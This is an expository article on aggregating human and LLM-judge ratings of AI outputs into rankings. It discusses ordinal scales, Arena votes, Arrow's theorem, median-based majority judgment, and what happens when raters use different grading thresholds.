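# Aggregating raters' scores and ordinal grades of AI outputs into consistent rankings

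## How AI outputs are graded and what a consistent ranking would be

Most of what a language model writes has no answer key, so developers and researchers use raters to judge such things as the quality of a lesson plan or the harmfulness of a reply to a dangerous request. Raters can be people or other language models (LLM judges). A rater either gives each answer a grade, which is a label from a short ordered list such as 0 to 4 or pass/fail, or picks the better of two answers. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure, such as averaging or majority vote, that combines all the raters' inputs into one ranking of the answers or of the models that wrote them.

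A consistent ranking may not match what the raters thought, because grades are coarse, some raters are stricter than others, and people disagree about what a good answer is. Voting theorists have studied closely related problems since the Marquis de Condorcet wrote about elections in 1785.

### Three ways of collecting judgements

Ordinal ratings are common in safety work. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) describe crowd raters who score each item from 0 (not harmful) to a maximum K (completely harmful), and trained raters who follow written guidelines and mark each item only safe or unsafe. Developers increasingly want the longer scale, because a safe/unsafe label doesn't distinguish mild violations from grave ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training, reviewers graded each answer 0 (unsafe),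 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe).

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a rater scores an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes/no question. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, awards 10 points for a complete 45-minute lesson plan, 6 if the activities build the lesson's target skills, and 9 if the language suits the learner's level. Faults subtract between 2 and 10 points. If the points are simply added, a complete plan in suitable language would earn 19 of the 25 even if its activities didn't build the target skills.

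With pairwise preferences, raters only compare answers. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, also LMArena), a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". For example, someone who wants help with a resignation letter might vote for a two-line answer over a full page. The site then reveals the models' names and, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes, combines the votes into a public leaderboard. It uses a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a strength and calculates the odds of winning from those strengths.

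Buyers choose models from leaderboards of this kind. Providers also watch user ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases on a five-point harmfulness scale. Developers train on the judgements too. They fit a reward model, a function that predicts which answer raters would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this second step can magnify a mistake in aggregation, because when the training pushes hard towards high scores, a small gap between two answers' scores can shift a large share of what the model produces. Developers use rubric scores as training rewards in the same way.

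### From perceived quality to a grade

One simple model covers all three methods. A rater perceives an answer's underlying quality more finely than any grade can express. The rater also has thresholds, the levels of quality that separate one grade from the next, and reports the grade whose range contains the answer. Morreau's *Grading in Groups*, a philosophical study of juries and expert panels, describes each grade as an unbroken interval of merit, with no overlap between grades and better grades covering higher intervals. A pass/fail criterion has one threshold, and a scale from 0 to 4 has four. In a pairwise comparison, the rater needs a threshold only to declare both answers bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu model that vote as one where even the better answer falls short of what the voter will accept.

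A rater might privately judge severity from 0 to 100 but grade harm from 0 to 4, with thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four answers that the rater judges to be 15, 42, 58 and 85 receive the grades 0, 2, 2 and 4. The grades don't reverse the order of any two answers, but the middle two tie despite their 16-point difference. An answer at 39 would have received a 1, although it is much closer to 42 than 58 is.

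A single rater with fixed thresholds never gives a higher grade to the item they perceive as less severe. If the rater perceives x as at least as severe as y, x reaches every threshold that y reaches, so its grade is at least as high. It follows that a strictly higher grade always means a strictly higher perceived severity. An equal grade means only that no threshold lies between the two items. Such ties are unavoidable when there are more distinguishable items than grades, so six answers on a five-grade scale must produce at least one. Morreau's example is the Michelin guide, which sorts tens of thousands of restaurants into four categories, from no stars to three.

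The trouble starts when several raters' grades have to go into one ranking, and it has three sources.

Different thresholds alone can make grades rank people differently from their total scores. Morreau imagines two job candidates who take two tests. Mr Easy, who marks one test, gives a B to scores as low as 60%. Ms Measly, who marks the other, requires at least 85% for a B and may give a D to anything up to 65%. Jack scores 63 with Easy and 88 with Measly, and gets two Bs. Jill scores 89 with Easy and 64 with Measly, and gets a B and a D. The grades alone put Jack first, but Jill has the higher total score, 153 to 151. Neither marker put the candidates in the wrong order. The ranking changed because both of Easy's scores fell within his wide B range, which hid Jill's 26-point lead, while Jack's 24-point lead with Measly still showed in the grades.

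Thresholds can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. It also rose among votes by the same voter, so changes in who voted do not explain the rise. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. Higher thresholds would produce this pattern, but so would voters learning to spot more flaws, which would lower perceived quality and leave thresholds unchanged. In either case, "bad" was a different grade in 2024 than in 2023, and a ranking that pools votes from both years is unfair to the models judged later.

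Grades also vary because of error. The same rater may give the same answer a different grade on another day, or respond to something unrelated to quality. Mishra and colleagues allow for this by replacing the sharp threshold with a probability of giving a grade of at least k, which rises with how severe the item seems to the rater. LLM judges make errors too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the judge MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers. Extra raters cancel out error only if they err independently, and copies of one LLM judge mostly do not. The same study estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between the errors of judges in panels that used a single Qwen3 model, so a majority vote among them added very little.

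Raters may also disagree about quality itself. Two careful raters may both understand a pair of answers and still rank them differently, because one cares more about brevity and the other about completeness. Halpern and colleagues argue that standard reward modelling treats such conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Where no shared truth exists, fitting the reward model means choosing a compromise between the raters, and the aggregation rule determines which one.

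In practice the three are hard to distinguish. A rater who grades everything one step more harshly may have lower thresholds for harm or may perceive more harm, and the grades are identical either way. This ambiguity is harmless for a ranking, since the rater's own order is the same in both cases. The ranking depends on whether the raters' orders differ and whether the aggregation rule compares grades across raters as though they shared thresholds.

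### What the numbers on a scale can bear

An average of grades does make that comparison, and it also assumes a particular kind of scale. The classic treatment of scales is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). A scale is ordinal if its numbers show only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. A scale is interval if equal differences in the numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with temperature in Celsius. The only relabellings that preserve this property multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

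Safety grades appear ordinal, since their labels don't guarantee that the step from "unsafe" to "borderline unsafe" is as large as the step from "borderline unsafe" to "borderline safe". Suppose the grades are numbered 0 to 3, and one answer gets 0 and 3 from two reviewers while another gets 1 and 1. The averages are 1.5 and 1, so the first answer ranks higher. If we renumber the grades 0, 4, 5 and 6, which keeps their order, the averages become 3 and 4, and the second answer ranks higher even though no reviewer has changed a grade.

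Stevens concluded that, strictly speaking, means "ought not to be used" with ordinal scales, but he added that they often give useful results and that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Researchers often average ordinal scores anyway. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports average safety scores on its 0-to-3 scale, and *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval*, a later philosophical paper, observes that the practice is routine in psychology, sociology, economics and medicine. It argues that a strict division into ordinal and interval scales is too blunt. That seems right, since a rater who has no exact unit of harm may still know that one gap is bigger than another, and a scale built on such knowledge contains more information than order alone. But how much more has to be determined empirically for each scale.

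Kendall's tau is the usual measure for comparing two finished rankings, and it uses only the order of the items. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the raters' underlying order of four answers is A, B, C, D, which gives six pairs. If the grades produce A, C, B, D, five pairs agree and one (B and C) is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the grades produce D, A, B, C, all three pairs with D are reversed and tau is 0. A complete reversal gives −1. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor reversal, so if the grades had tied B and C instead of reversing them, the simplest version of tau would be 5/6. Other versions also adjust the divisor for ties.

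Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that three in four pairs are in the same order. Published values are often near that level. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having an LLM judge compare each one with a fixed reference model, then compared the results with Arena's ranking by human votes. Across a dozen reference models, tau ranged from 0.43 to 0.54. Tau counts every swapped pair equally, so a ranking that swaps the top two models can score the same as one that swaps the bottom two. This is a serious limitation for somebody who only wants the best model.

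### Why agreement is not correctness

Agreement among raters, which evaluators often cite to defend a ranking, is evidence of reliability, meaning that grading again would give the same result. Validity, meaning that the result is right, is a separate matter. A judge that always prefers the first answer it sees will repeat its verdicts perfectly, but they carry no information about quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found LLM judges whose agreement with themselves exceeded 0.95 despite a severe bias towards one position.

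Panels of people can fail similarly. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reexamines ratings of 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems about 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Each panel was internally consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, where 1 would mean no noise. But the two panels' average ratings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations of 0.006 to 0.072 across the four qualities. Which system wrote a summary accounted for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would give. The crowd's ratings consistently reflected something other than differences between the systems, so a ranking of systems based on them would be close to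 arbitrary.

Narayanan adds that this does not make the experts right. The panels also worked under different conditions, since only the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. The comparison does show that "agreement with humans" cannot be treated as one quantity regardless of which humans gave the scores.

Raters can agree on the order of outputs without agreeing on their grades. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet their rankings of the harm categories were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) notes that a marking system can also reproduce the overall spread of the human marks while getting the order entirely wrong. If one rater gives four essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and another gives them 4, 3, 2, 1,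 the spread is identical but the order is reversed, so tau is −1.

### Arrow's theorem

Even flawless raters can disagree about quality, and their majority preferences can then be inconsistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B (raters 1 and 3), B to C (raters 1 and 2), and C to A (raters 2 and 3). This cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, leaves no best answer even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

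Preferences over real models can also produce a clear winner without ranking all the models consistently. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, but the full set of preferences did not form a total ordering.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer rule could avoid the circle. He laid down five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states in their modern form. Applied to raters and answers, they are:

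- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the raters hand in, ties included.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every rater strictly prefers one answer to another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose strict preferences the result follows in every possible case.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two answers in the result depends only on how the raters order those two.

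Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives and a finite number of people. Pairwise majority does not always produce an ordering. The Borda count, which scores each answer by the number of others it beats, summed over raters, violates independence. Suppose one rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B scores eight and A scores seven, so B comes first. If the first rater now moves B to the bottom, B's score drops to six and A wins, even though every rater still orders A and B as before.

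Independence is the most disputed of the conditions, and people often confuse it with the requirement that removing an answer leave the order of the others unchanged. Independence instead concerns how the ranking of a fixed set of answers could change if the raters had different opinions, although Arrow himself introduced it with an example of removal, in which a candidate dies after the vote.

The theorem also describes only what could happen, so it matters less where raters' opinions have some structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters never produce a circle if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along one line, each voter has a favourite point on it, and the voter likes options less the further they lie from that point on either side. Raters who differed only over the ideal length of an answer would fit this description,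 but raters who weigh accuracy, tone and safety differently may not.

A further way out is to collect more than rankings. "Good" against "acceptable" and "good" against "terrible" express the same preference, and Arrow's framework cannot tell them apart. Grades can. Suppose the three raters in the circle above had graded quality from 0 to 4, with 4 the best:

| Rater | Ranking | Grade of A | Grade of B | Grade of C |
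|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Median | | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Ranking by the median, the middle of the three grades, puts B first, then A, then C. Ranking by median can never produce a circle, because each answer gets its own median and grades come in a fixed order. With an odd number of raters, at least three, median grading satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Independence then means that the order of two answers depends only on the grades those two received. Arrow came to see the point late in life, saying in a 2012 interview that having voters sort candidates into three or four classes "changes the nature of voting."

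The escape depends on raters meaning the same thing by each grade. Suppose rater 1 starts to demand more for a 2 or a 3, so that B now gets a 1. B's median falls from 3 to 1 and A takes first place, although no rater's opinion of any answer has changed. If raters could set their thresholds anywhere, a set of grades would carry no more information than the rankings it implies, and Morreau has proved that a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies.

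## Theorems on shared scales: what means and medians preserve

Even when all raters use the same thresholds, a ranking by mean depends on the numbers chosen for the labels, as with the renumbered safety grades above. Suppose two raters grade answers from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Both give X a 3, while Y gets a 1 and a 4, so X leads by 3 to 2.5. If we number the top grade 9 instead of 4, Y's mean rises to 5 and Y leads. Y leads whenever the top number is above 5, because the step from the third grade to the fourth is then larger than the two lower steps combined.

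Much smaller changes can be enough. Grabisch (2008), in *How to score alternatives when criteria are scored on an ordinal scale*, imagines three students with marks in three subjects on a five-grade scale, here written A to E. P gets A, C, C, Q gets B, B, B, and R gets D, B, A. Four plausible ways of turning the letters into numbers produce four different rankings:

| Numbers for A, B, C, D, E | Mean of P | Mean of Q | Mean of R | Ranking |
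|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 6.67 | 7.5 | 6.67 | Q first, P and R tied |
| 10, 7, 5, 2, 0 | 6.67 | 7 | 6.33 | Q, P, R |
| 10, 6, 5, 2, 0 | 6.67 | 6 | 6 | P first, Q and R tied |
| 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | all tied |

### When the numbering cannot matter

If two items have different grade distributions, their means come in the same order under every increasing numbering of the grades exactly when one item stochastically dominates the other. One item dominates another if its share of grades at or above each grade is at least as large as the other's, and strictly larger for at least one grade.

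The proof is short. Number four grades v₁ < v₂ < v₃ < v₄, and let S₂, S₃ and S₄ be the shares of an item's grades that lie at or above the second, third and fourth grade. Every grade is worth at least v₁, and reaching each higher grade adds one more step, so

mean = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)·S₂ + (v₃ − v₂)·S₃ + (v₄ − v₃)·S₄

A longer scale adds one term for each extra step. When we subtract Y's mean from X's, v₁ cancels, leaving the sum of each step multiplied by the difference between the two items' shares at that step. Because every step is positive, X has the higher mean under any numbering if no difference favours Y and at least one favours X. If some differences favour X and others favour Y, we can put either item ahead by sufficiently lengthening a step that favours it. In the opening example the differences are +½, +½ and −½, so a long enough top step puts Y ahead. Had X received a 3 and a 4,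 the differences would have been +½, +½ and 0, and no numbering could have put Y ahead.

A pass/fail scale has only one step, so the numbers assigned to the grades can never change the order. Each extra grade adds a step where the comparison might reverse.

In *Revisiting the evidence for a cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, Schroeder and Yitzhaki (2015) derive the same condition for a continuous scale and count how often real data fail it. In German survey data from 2007 to 2012 on satisfaction with seven areas of life, neither group dominated in 24 of 42 comparisons between German and non-German residents, or in 41 of 42 comparisons between men and women. In the mathematics scores of 34 countries in PISA, the international school test, they found no dominance in 273 of 561 pairs of countries, so a different scaling of the test could reverse the order of nearly half the pairs. However,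 they derived each country's curve from 1,000 points, and some of the curves may cross only slightly, among the very best or very worst pupils.

A standard regression on German workers gives the well-known result that people with higher incomes are more satisfied with their lives. When Schroeder and Yitzhaki shrank the distances between the low satisfaction grades, the same regression associated higher income with lower satisfaction.

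How serious this problem is depends on how unequal the steps between grades must be to reverse a result. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, built an index that runs from 0 for equal steps to 1 for maximally unequal ones, and looked for the least unequal numbering that would reverse each published result. They reproduced 72 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 3,163 coefficients of interest. For about 60% of the results, some increasing numbering reverses the sign. But respondents' steps in their own experiment were only mildly unequal, and the share fell to about 20% when Kaiser and Lepinteur allowed no more inequality than the upper bound they estimated from that experiment. Effect sizes were less robust than signs. The estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could change tenfold under numberings that were still plausible.

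That is moderately encouraging for rankings, which depend only on the sign of a difference. It may not carry over to harm scales, because the people studied were rating their own lives on scales with evenly numbered points. On a harm scale, a step such as "borderline unsafe" to "unsafe" could be far larger than the steps next to it. An evaluator can still check for dominance, which takes three subtractions per pair on a four-grade scale, and report which places in a ranking depend on how the grades are numbered.

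### Differences hidden inside a grade

Dominance settles the order of the average grades, but the order of average underlying quality can differ, because two items with the same grade need not be equally good. On the earlier harm scale from 0 to 4, with thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80, suppose two raters judge the harm of one answer to be 81 and 41, and that of another to be 100 and 38. The first answer gets grades of 4 and 2, and the second gets 4 and 1. The first dominates, so it ranks as more harmful under any numbering, even though its average perceived harm is 61, against 69 for the second.

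Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, found the same reversal when they estimated underlying happiness from survey answers. In their example, 20% of group A are "very happy", 25% "pretty happy" and 55% "not too happy", compared with 15%, 30% and 55% of group B, so group A dominates. Bond and Lang then assume that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, set the two thresholds between answers at 0 and 1, and calculate the mean and spread that would produce these percentages. Group A's mean is −0.18 and group B's is −0.14, so B is happier on average. A needs a wider spread to account for its extra "very happy" members, and because more than half of the group is below the lower threshold, the wider spread also implies greater misery at the bottom.

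Their main theorem generalises this to two groups whose underlying distributions have the same shape and differ only in centre and spread. Unless the spreads are equal, the cumulative curves cross, so neither group dominates on the underlying scale. We can then stretch the scale beyond the last threshold in one tail, where the group with the wider spread has more members. Nobody crosses a threshold, so no answers change, but enough stretching reverses the order of the means. We therefore can't tell from answers in a few categories which group is happier on average without further assumptions about the distribution.

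The theorem assumes that happiness has no upper or lower limit, and Bond and Lang acknowledge that with limits, the curves never cross in some cases. Whether harm has a limit is debatable. In the journal version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), they reversed the standard findings in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they consider plausible.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales (short scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the grades as ordinary numbers. They show that this can create a difference between groups whose underlying means are equal, hide a real difference, or reverse its direction. All three errors can occur when one group's opinions are more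 spread out than the other's, because the end grades cut off the extremes. Averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't help, since adding raters with the same thresholds only gives a more precise estimate of the same distorted number.

Liddell and Kruschke's remedy is the ordered-probit model, which estimates the thresholds together with the mean and spread of a normal distribution behind the grades. Bond and Lang object that the resulting order depends on assuming a normal distribution, since a lognormal one can fit the same grades and give the opposite order. Schroeder and Yitzhaki warn that the common version of such models, which allows groups to differ only in their centre, imposes dominance whether or not the data show it. In eight yearly comparisons of German and non-German residents, one such model (an ordered logit) found five significant differences in satisfaction, but in three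 of those five years neither group's actual answers dominated. Estimating a separate spread for each group, as Liddell and Kruschke do, avoids imposing dominance, but the order still depends on the assumed normal distribution.

No statistical method can remove the need for judgement here. *Ordinal data* (2025), a blog post on statistics, points out that ranking a death as worse than a heart attack doesn't determine whether it is worse than two heart attacks, or ten, or fifty. A developer has to make a similar trade-off when comparing a model that produced one grave failure with one that produced ten mild ones. If the developer averages the scores, the trade-off is determined by whatever numbers happen to be on the labels.

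### Why the median survives relabelling

Medians are order statistics, which avoid the numbering problem. An order statistic picks out a grade by its position, such as the highest, the lowest or the third highest. An increasing renumbering keeps all the grades in the same order, so the third-highest grade stays third highest, and if X's third-highest grade was better than Y's before the renumbering, it is still better afterward.

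By the same reasoning, if the raters share thresholds and their number is odd, an item's median grade is the grade that corresponds to its median perceived quality. A strictly higher median grade therefore guarantees a strictly higher median perceived quality. A higher mean grade does not guarantee a higher mean perceived quality, as the example of the two harmful answers shows.

Balinski and Laraki (2007) prove in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* that, within a broad class of rules, only order statistics are immune to renumbering the scale. Rules in this class calculate an item's final grade from that item's grades alone, treat the raters equally, return a unanimous grade unchanged, never lower the result when a rater raises a grade, and change the result only slightly when the grades change slightly. Suppose such a rule gave an item a final grade strictly between two neighboring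 grades it had received. We could renumber the scale so that all the received grades kept their numbers and only the values between them moved. The rule would have to return the same number because its inputs were the same, yet the renumbering would require a different one. The final grade must therefore be one of the grades that the raters gave. It must also always come from the same position in the sorted list of grades, because renumbering can turn any five different grades into any other five.

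Balinski and Laraki note that measurement theorists had already proved versions of this result. Grabisch credits Ovchinnikov (1996) and later Marichal and Mesiar (2004) with the basic work on which kinds of average are meaningful for scales with a finite number of grades.

With an even number of raters, the usual median averages the two middle grades, so it is not an order statistic. For two raters it is the mean, and it would reverse the order of X and Y in the opening example when the top grade is renumbered as 9. Balinski and Laraki take the lower of the two middle grades instead. That gives X a 3 and Y a 1 under any numbering.

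The highest and lowest grades are equally immune to relabelling, and a safety team might prefer to rank answers by the most severe grade any rater gave, but one careless rater could then decide an answer's place. Balinski and Laraki choose the middle grade, following the statistician Francis Galton, who wrote in 1907 that a majority would condemn any other estimate as too high or too low. The median is also harder to manipulate than the mean. Any rater can raise the mean by exaggerating, but a rater whose grade is already above the median can't raise the median.

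### Majority judgment

Medians on short scales often tie, so Balinski and Laraki add a tie-break. The complete procedure, majority judgment, has four steps:

1. Sort each item's grades from lowest to highest.
2. Find the middle grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if their number is even. This is the item's majority-grade.
3. Rank the items by majority-grade.
4. If two items tie, remove one copy of the majority-grade from each and return to step 2 with the grades that are left.

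Balinski and Laraki work through the case of a candidate who receives 7, 7, 9, 10 and 11 from five raters, on a Danish school scale that runs from 0 to 13. Suppose a second candidate receives 3, 8, 9, 9 and 9:

| Round | First candidate's grades | Majority-grade | Second candidate's grades | Majority-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, **9**, 10, 11 | 9 | 3, 8, **9**, 9, 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7, **7**, 10, 11 | 7 | 3, **8**, 9, 9 | 8 |

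The second candidate wins in round 2, by 8 to 7, although its mean is lower (7.6 against 8.8). If we kept removing grades, the first candidate's would come out in the order 9, 7, 10, 7, 11. Majority judgment compares two such sequences at the first position where they differ, and the candidate with the higher grade there wins.

When the same number of raters grade both items and one item dominates, majority judgment ranks it first. Each grade in its sequence is at least as good as the grade in the same position in the other item's sequence, and at least one is better. Majority judgment and the mean can therefore disagree only about pairs whose order by mean depends on how the grades are numbered.

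The majority-judgment verdict on those pairs is stable but not necessarily right. Suppose five raters grade the harm of one answer 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, and all give another answer 1. The second answer has the higher median, so it ranks as more harmful, although two of the five raters considered the first completely harmful. Kaiser and Lepinteur acknowledge that relabelling doesn't affect estimates of the median, but they study the mean because most policy questions concern it. Somebody who wants to know the total harm from a model's answers also needs the mean.

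Balinski and Laraki tested their method at a wine competition near Bordeaux in June 2006, where 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, assessed 1,247 wines. The judges normally give points for 14 attributes and add them up, but there was strong evidence that they decided on the medal first and then found points to match. They preferred the simpler task of choosing one of five descriptions, from "Mediocre" to "Excellent". But 97% of their grades fell on only three of these levels, and the preliminary evaluation recommended a scale with more levels.

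### A common language of grades

Balinski and Laraki regard this as an answer to Arrow's theorem. In their view, the theorem shows that "without a common language, there can be no consistent collective decision". Grades such as "Good" supply that language, since their meaning doesn't depend on which other items are competing. They also distinguish grades from preferences, since a wine judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits.

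They also prove that no rule in their class gives results that stay the same when each rater's grades are renumbered separately, so without a common language of grades, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

The proof does not settle whether a common language exists. Balinski and Laraki say that figure skating, diving and piano competitions already have one, but that it remains an open question how to define one in general. Morreau replies that raters may share the words without sharing the thresholds for using them. Survey evidence favours Morreau. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups used the same thresholds when reporting happiness, and the tests consistently rejected that hypothesis. Trained raters with written guidelines should agree more closely on thresholds than survey respondents do, but this has to be checked for each panel.

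### Ties, extra raters and head-to-head defeats

Critics also object to majority judgment for reasons that apply even if raters share a perfect common language. Brams and Potthoff (2015), in *The Paradox of Grading Systems*, note that ties for the highest median are common when there are few grades. Majority judgment has a tie-break for such cases, and Balinski and Laraki prove that it leaves two items tied only if they received identical sets of grades. But identical sets are common on short scales. Five raters can produce only 126 different sets with five grades, so 1,247 wines must include many exact ties, and only six sets on a pass/fail scale. The tie-break can also make a place in the ranking depend on a single rater, as it did in round 2 above.

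Medians also have a stranger defect, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox, where extra support can make an item lose. Suppose three raters all give X a 2, and give Y 1, 1 and 4. X wins with a median of 2 to Y's 1. Two more raters then prefer X, each giving it a 4 and Y a 3. X's grades are now 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, with a median of 2, while Y's are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, with a median of 3, so Y wins. This can't happen with means, because each new rater who prefers X adds more to X's total than to Y's.

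The median is working as designed, since three of the five raters gave X exactly a 2 and three gave Y at least a 3. In an election the paradox is serious, because X's supporters would have done better not to vote. Paid raters and LLM judges do not choose whether to take part, so the practical danger in AI evaluation is that adding raters to settle a close comparison may change the winner even though all the new raters favoured the old one.

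Brams and Potthoff's main concern is that the winner on grades can lose head to head, meaning that more raters grade some other item higher than the winner than the reverse. In their simplest case, two raters give A a 2 and B a 0, and three give A a 0 and B a 1. A has the higher mean, 0.8 to 0.6, but B wins the vote by three to two. The median agrees with the vote in that case. It doesn't always, as their example with nine raters shows:

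| Number of raters | Grade of A | Grade of B | Grade of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A wins on the mean and B on the median. C wins head to head, beating A by three raters to two and B by four to two, with the other raters indifferent.

Brams and Potthoff estimated how often the winner on the mean differs from the head-to-head winner by simulating raters who gave every grade with equal probability. The two rules disagreed in 22% to 56% of cases, depending on the numbers of raters, items and grades, and disagreed more often as the number of items rose. These figures include partial disagreements, where one rule has several joint winners and the other has only some of them. Random grades also make all the items about equally good, and Brams and Potthoff say that their results almost surely overestimate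 the real frequency. They prove that with only two grades, the mean, the median with its tie-break, the Borda count and the head-to-head vote all choose the same winner, but a pass/fail scale loses distinctions that longer scales record.

Assigning different numbers to the grades wouldn't resolve the conflict. Suppose three raters give X the grades 1, 2 and 4, and give Y, in the same order, 2, 3 and 1. X's sorted grades (4, 2, 1) dominate Y's (3, 2, 1), so X wins under every numbering and under majority judgment, even though two of the three raters prefer Y.

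Balinski and Laraki reply that a head-to-head winner doesn't always deserve to win. They use an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, in which A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and also beats C. The rankings of 33 of these voters form cycles that place each of the three candidates first, second and third equally often. If these voters cancel out, as the mathematician Donald Saari has argued they should, the remaining 48 prefer B to A by 28 to 20. The reply will persuade only those who accept the cancellation, which violates Arrow's independence condition by making the choice between A and B depend on where voters placed C.

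For graded answers, a more direct way to choose is to check whether the three raters share thresholds. If they do, a 4 from one rater means a better answer than a 3 from another, and X has a strong claim to first place. If they don't, comparing those two grades is meaningless, and the two-to-one vote for Y is the safer guide because it only compares grades given by the same rater.

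## Theorems on graders with different thresholds

When raters use different thresholds, their grades can rank two items in the wrong order even though every rater graded both correctly by their own standards. In Morreau's example, the lenient Mr Easy and the strict Ms Measly grade two job candidates. Jack ranks above Jill because he gets two Bs and she gets a B and a D, although her total score is higher.

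Jill comes first under any method that treats the two markers equally, including the sum, average, maximum and minimum, because her higher score beats Jack's higher score (89 to 88) and her lower score beats his lower one (64 to 63). Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The Wisdom of Collective Grading*, construct a similar case with two risk assessors. Mr Queasy gives the grade "good chance" to any threat he puts above 35%. Ms Breezy requires 60% for that grade, and calls a threat "unlikely" up to 38%. For one threat, Mr Queasy's private estimate is 36% and Ms Breezy's is 61%. For another, his is 62% and hers is 37%. The first threat gets two "good chance" grades and the second gets a "good chance" and an "unlikely", although the second has the higher pair of estimates. Lyon and Morreau adapted these thresholds from a 1986 survey of what people mean by such words, so differences of this size are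 realistic.

This kind of reversal cannot happen when all raters share the same thresholds. Suppose each item's estimates are sorted from highest to lowest, and each of the first item's estimates is at least as high as the second item's estimate in the same position. Each of the first item's estimates then reaches every threshold that the second item's corresponding estimate reaches, so the first item's sorted grades are at least as good too. However, somebody who sees only the grades may not know whether the raters share thresholds.

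### What a set of grades leaves open

To describe this uncertainty, Morreau defines an *interpretation* as a complete set of thresholds. The *import* of a set of grades is the collection of all underlying estimates that could have produced it, given what the person combining the grades knows about the raters' interpretations.

The result matters less when we know more about the thresholds. If we knew that Easy and Measly shared thresholds, we could rule out Jack and Jill's actual scores, because a 63 can't earn a B if a 64 earns a D. If we know nothing about the thresholds, those scores remain possible. They also remain possible if we know each marker's exact thresholds, since Easy gives a B to both a 63 and an 89, but then we would at least know not to trust Jack's lead.

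Soundness links the grades to the estimates. A grading rule ranks items by their grades. What Morreau calls a merit function ranks them by the raters' underlying estimates, for example by averaging. The grading rule is sound relative to the merit function if two things hold for every set of grades and all the estimates in its import:

- whenever the rule ranks x at least as high as y, the merit function does too;
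- whenever the rule ranks x strictly above y, the merit function does too.

A funding panel with a sound rule could tell a rejected applicant that any opinions consistent with its experts' grades would have produced the same order.

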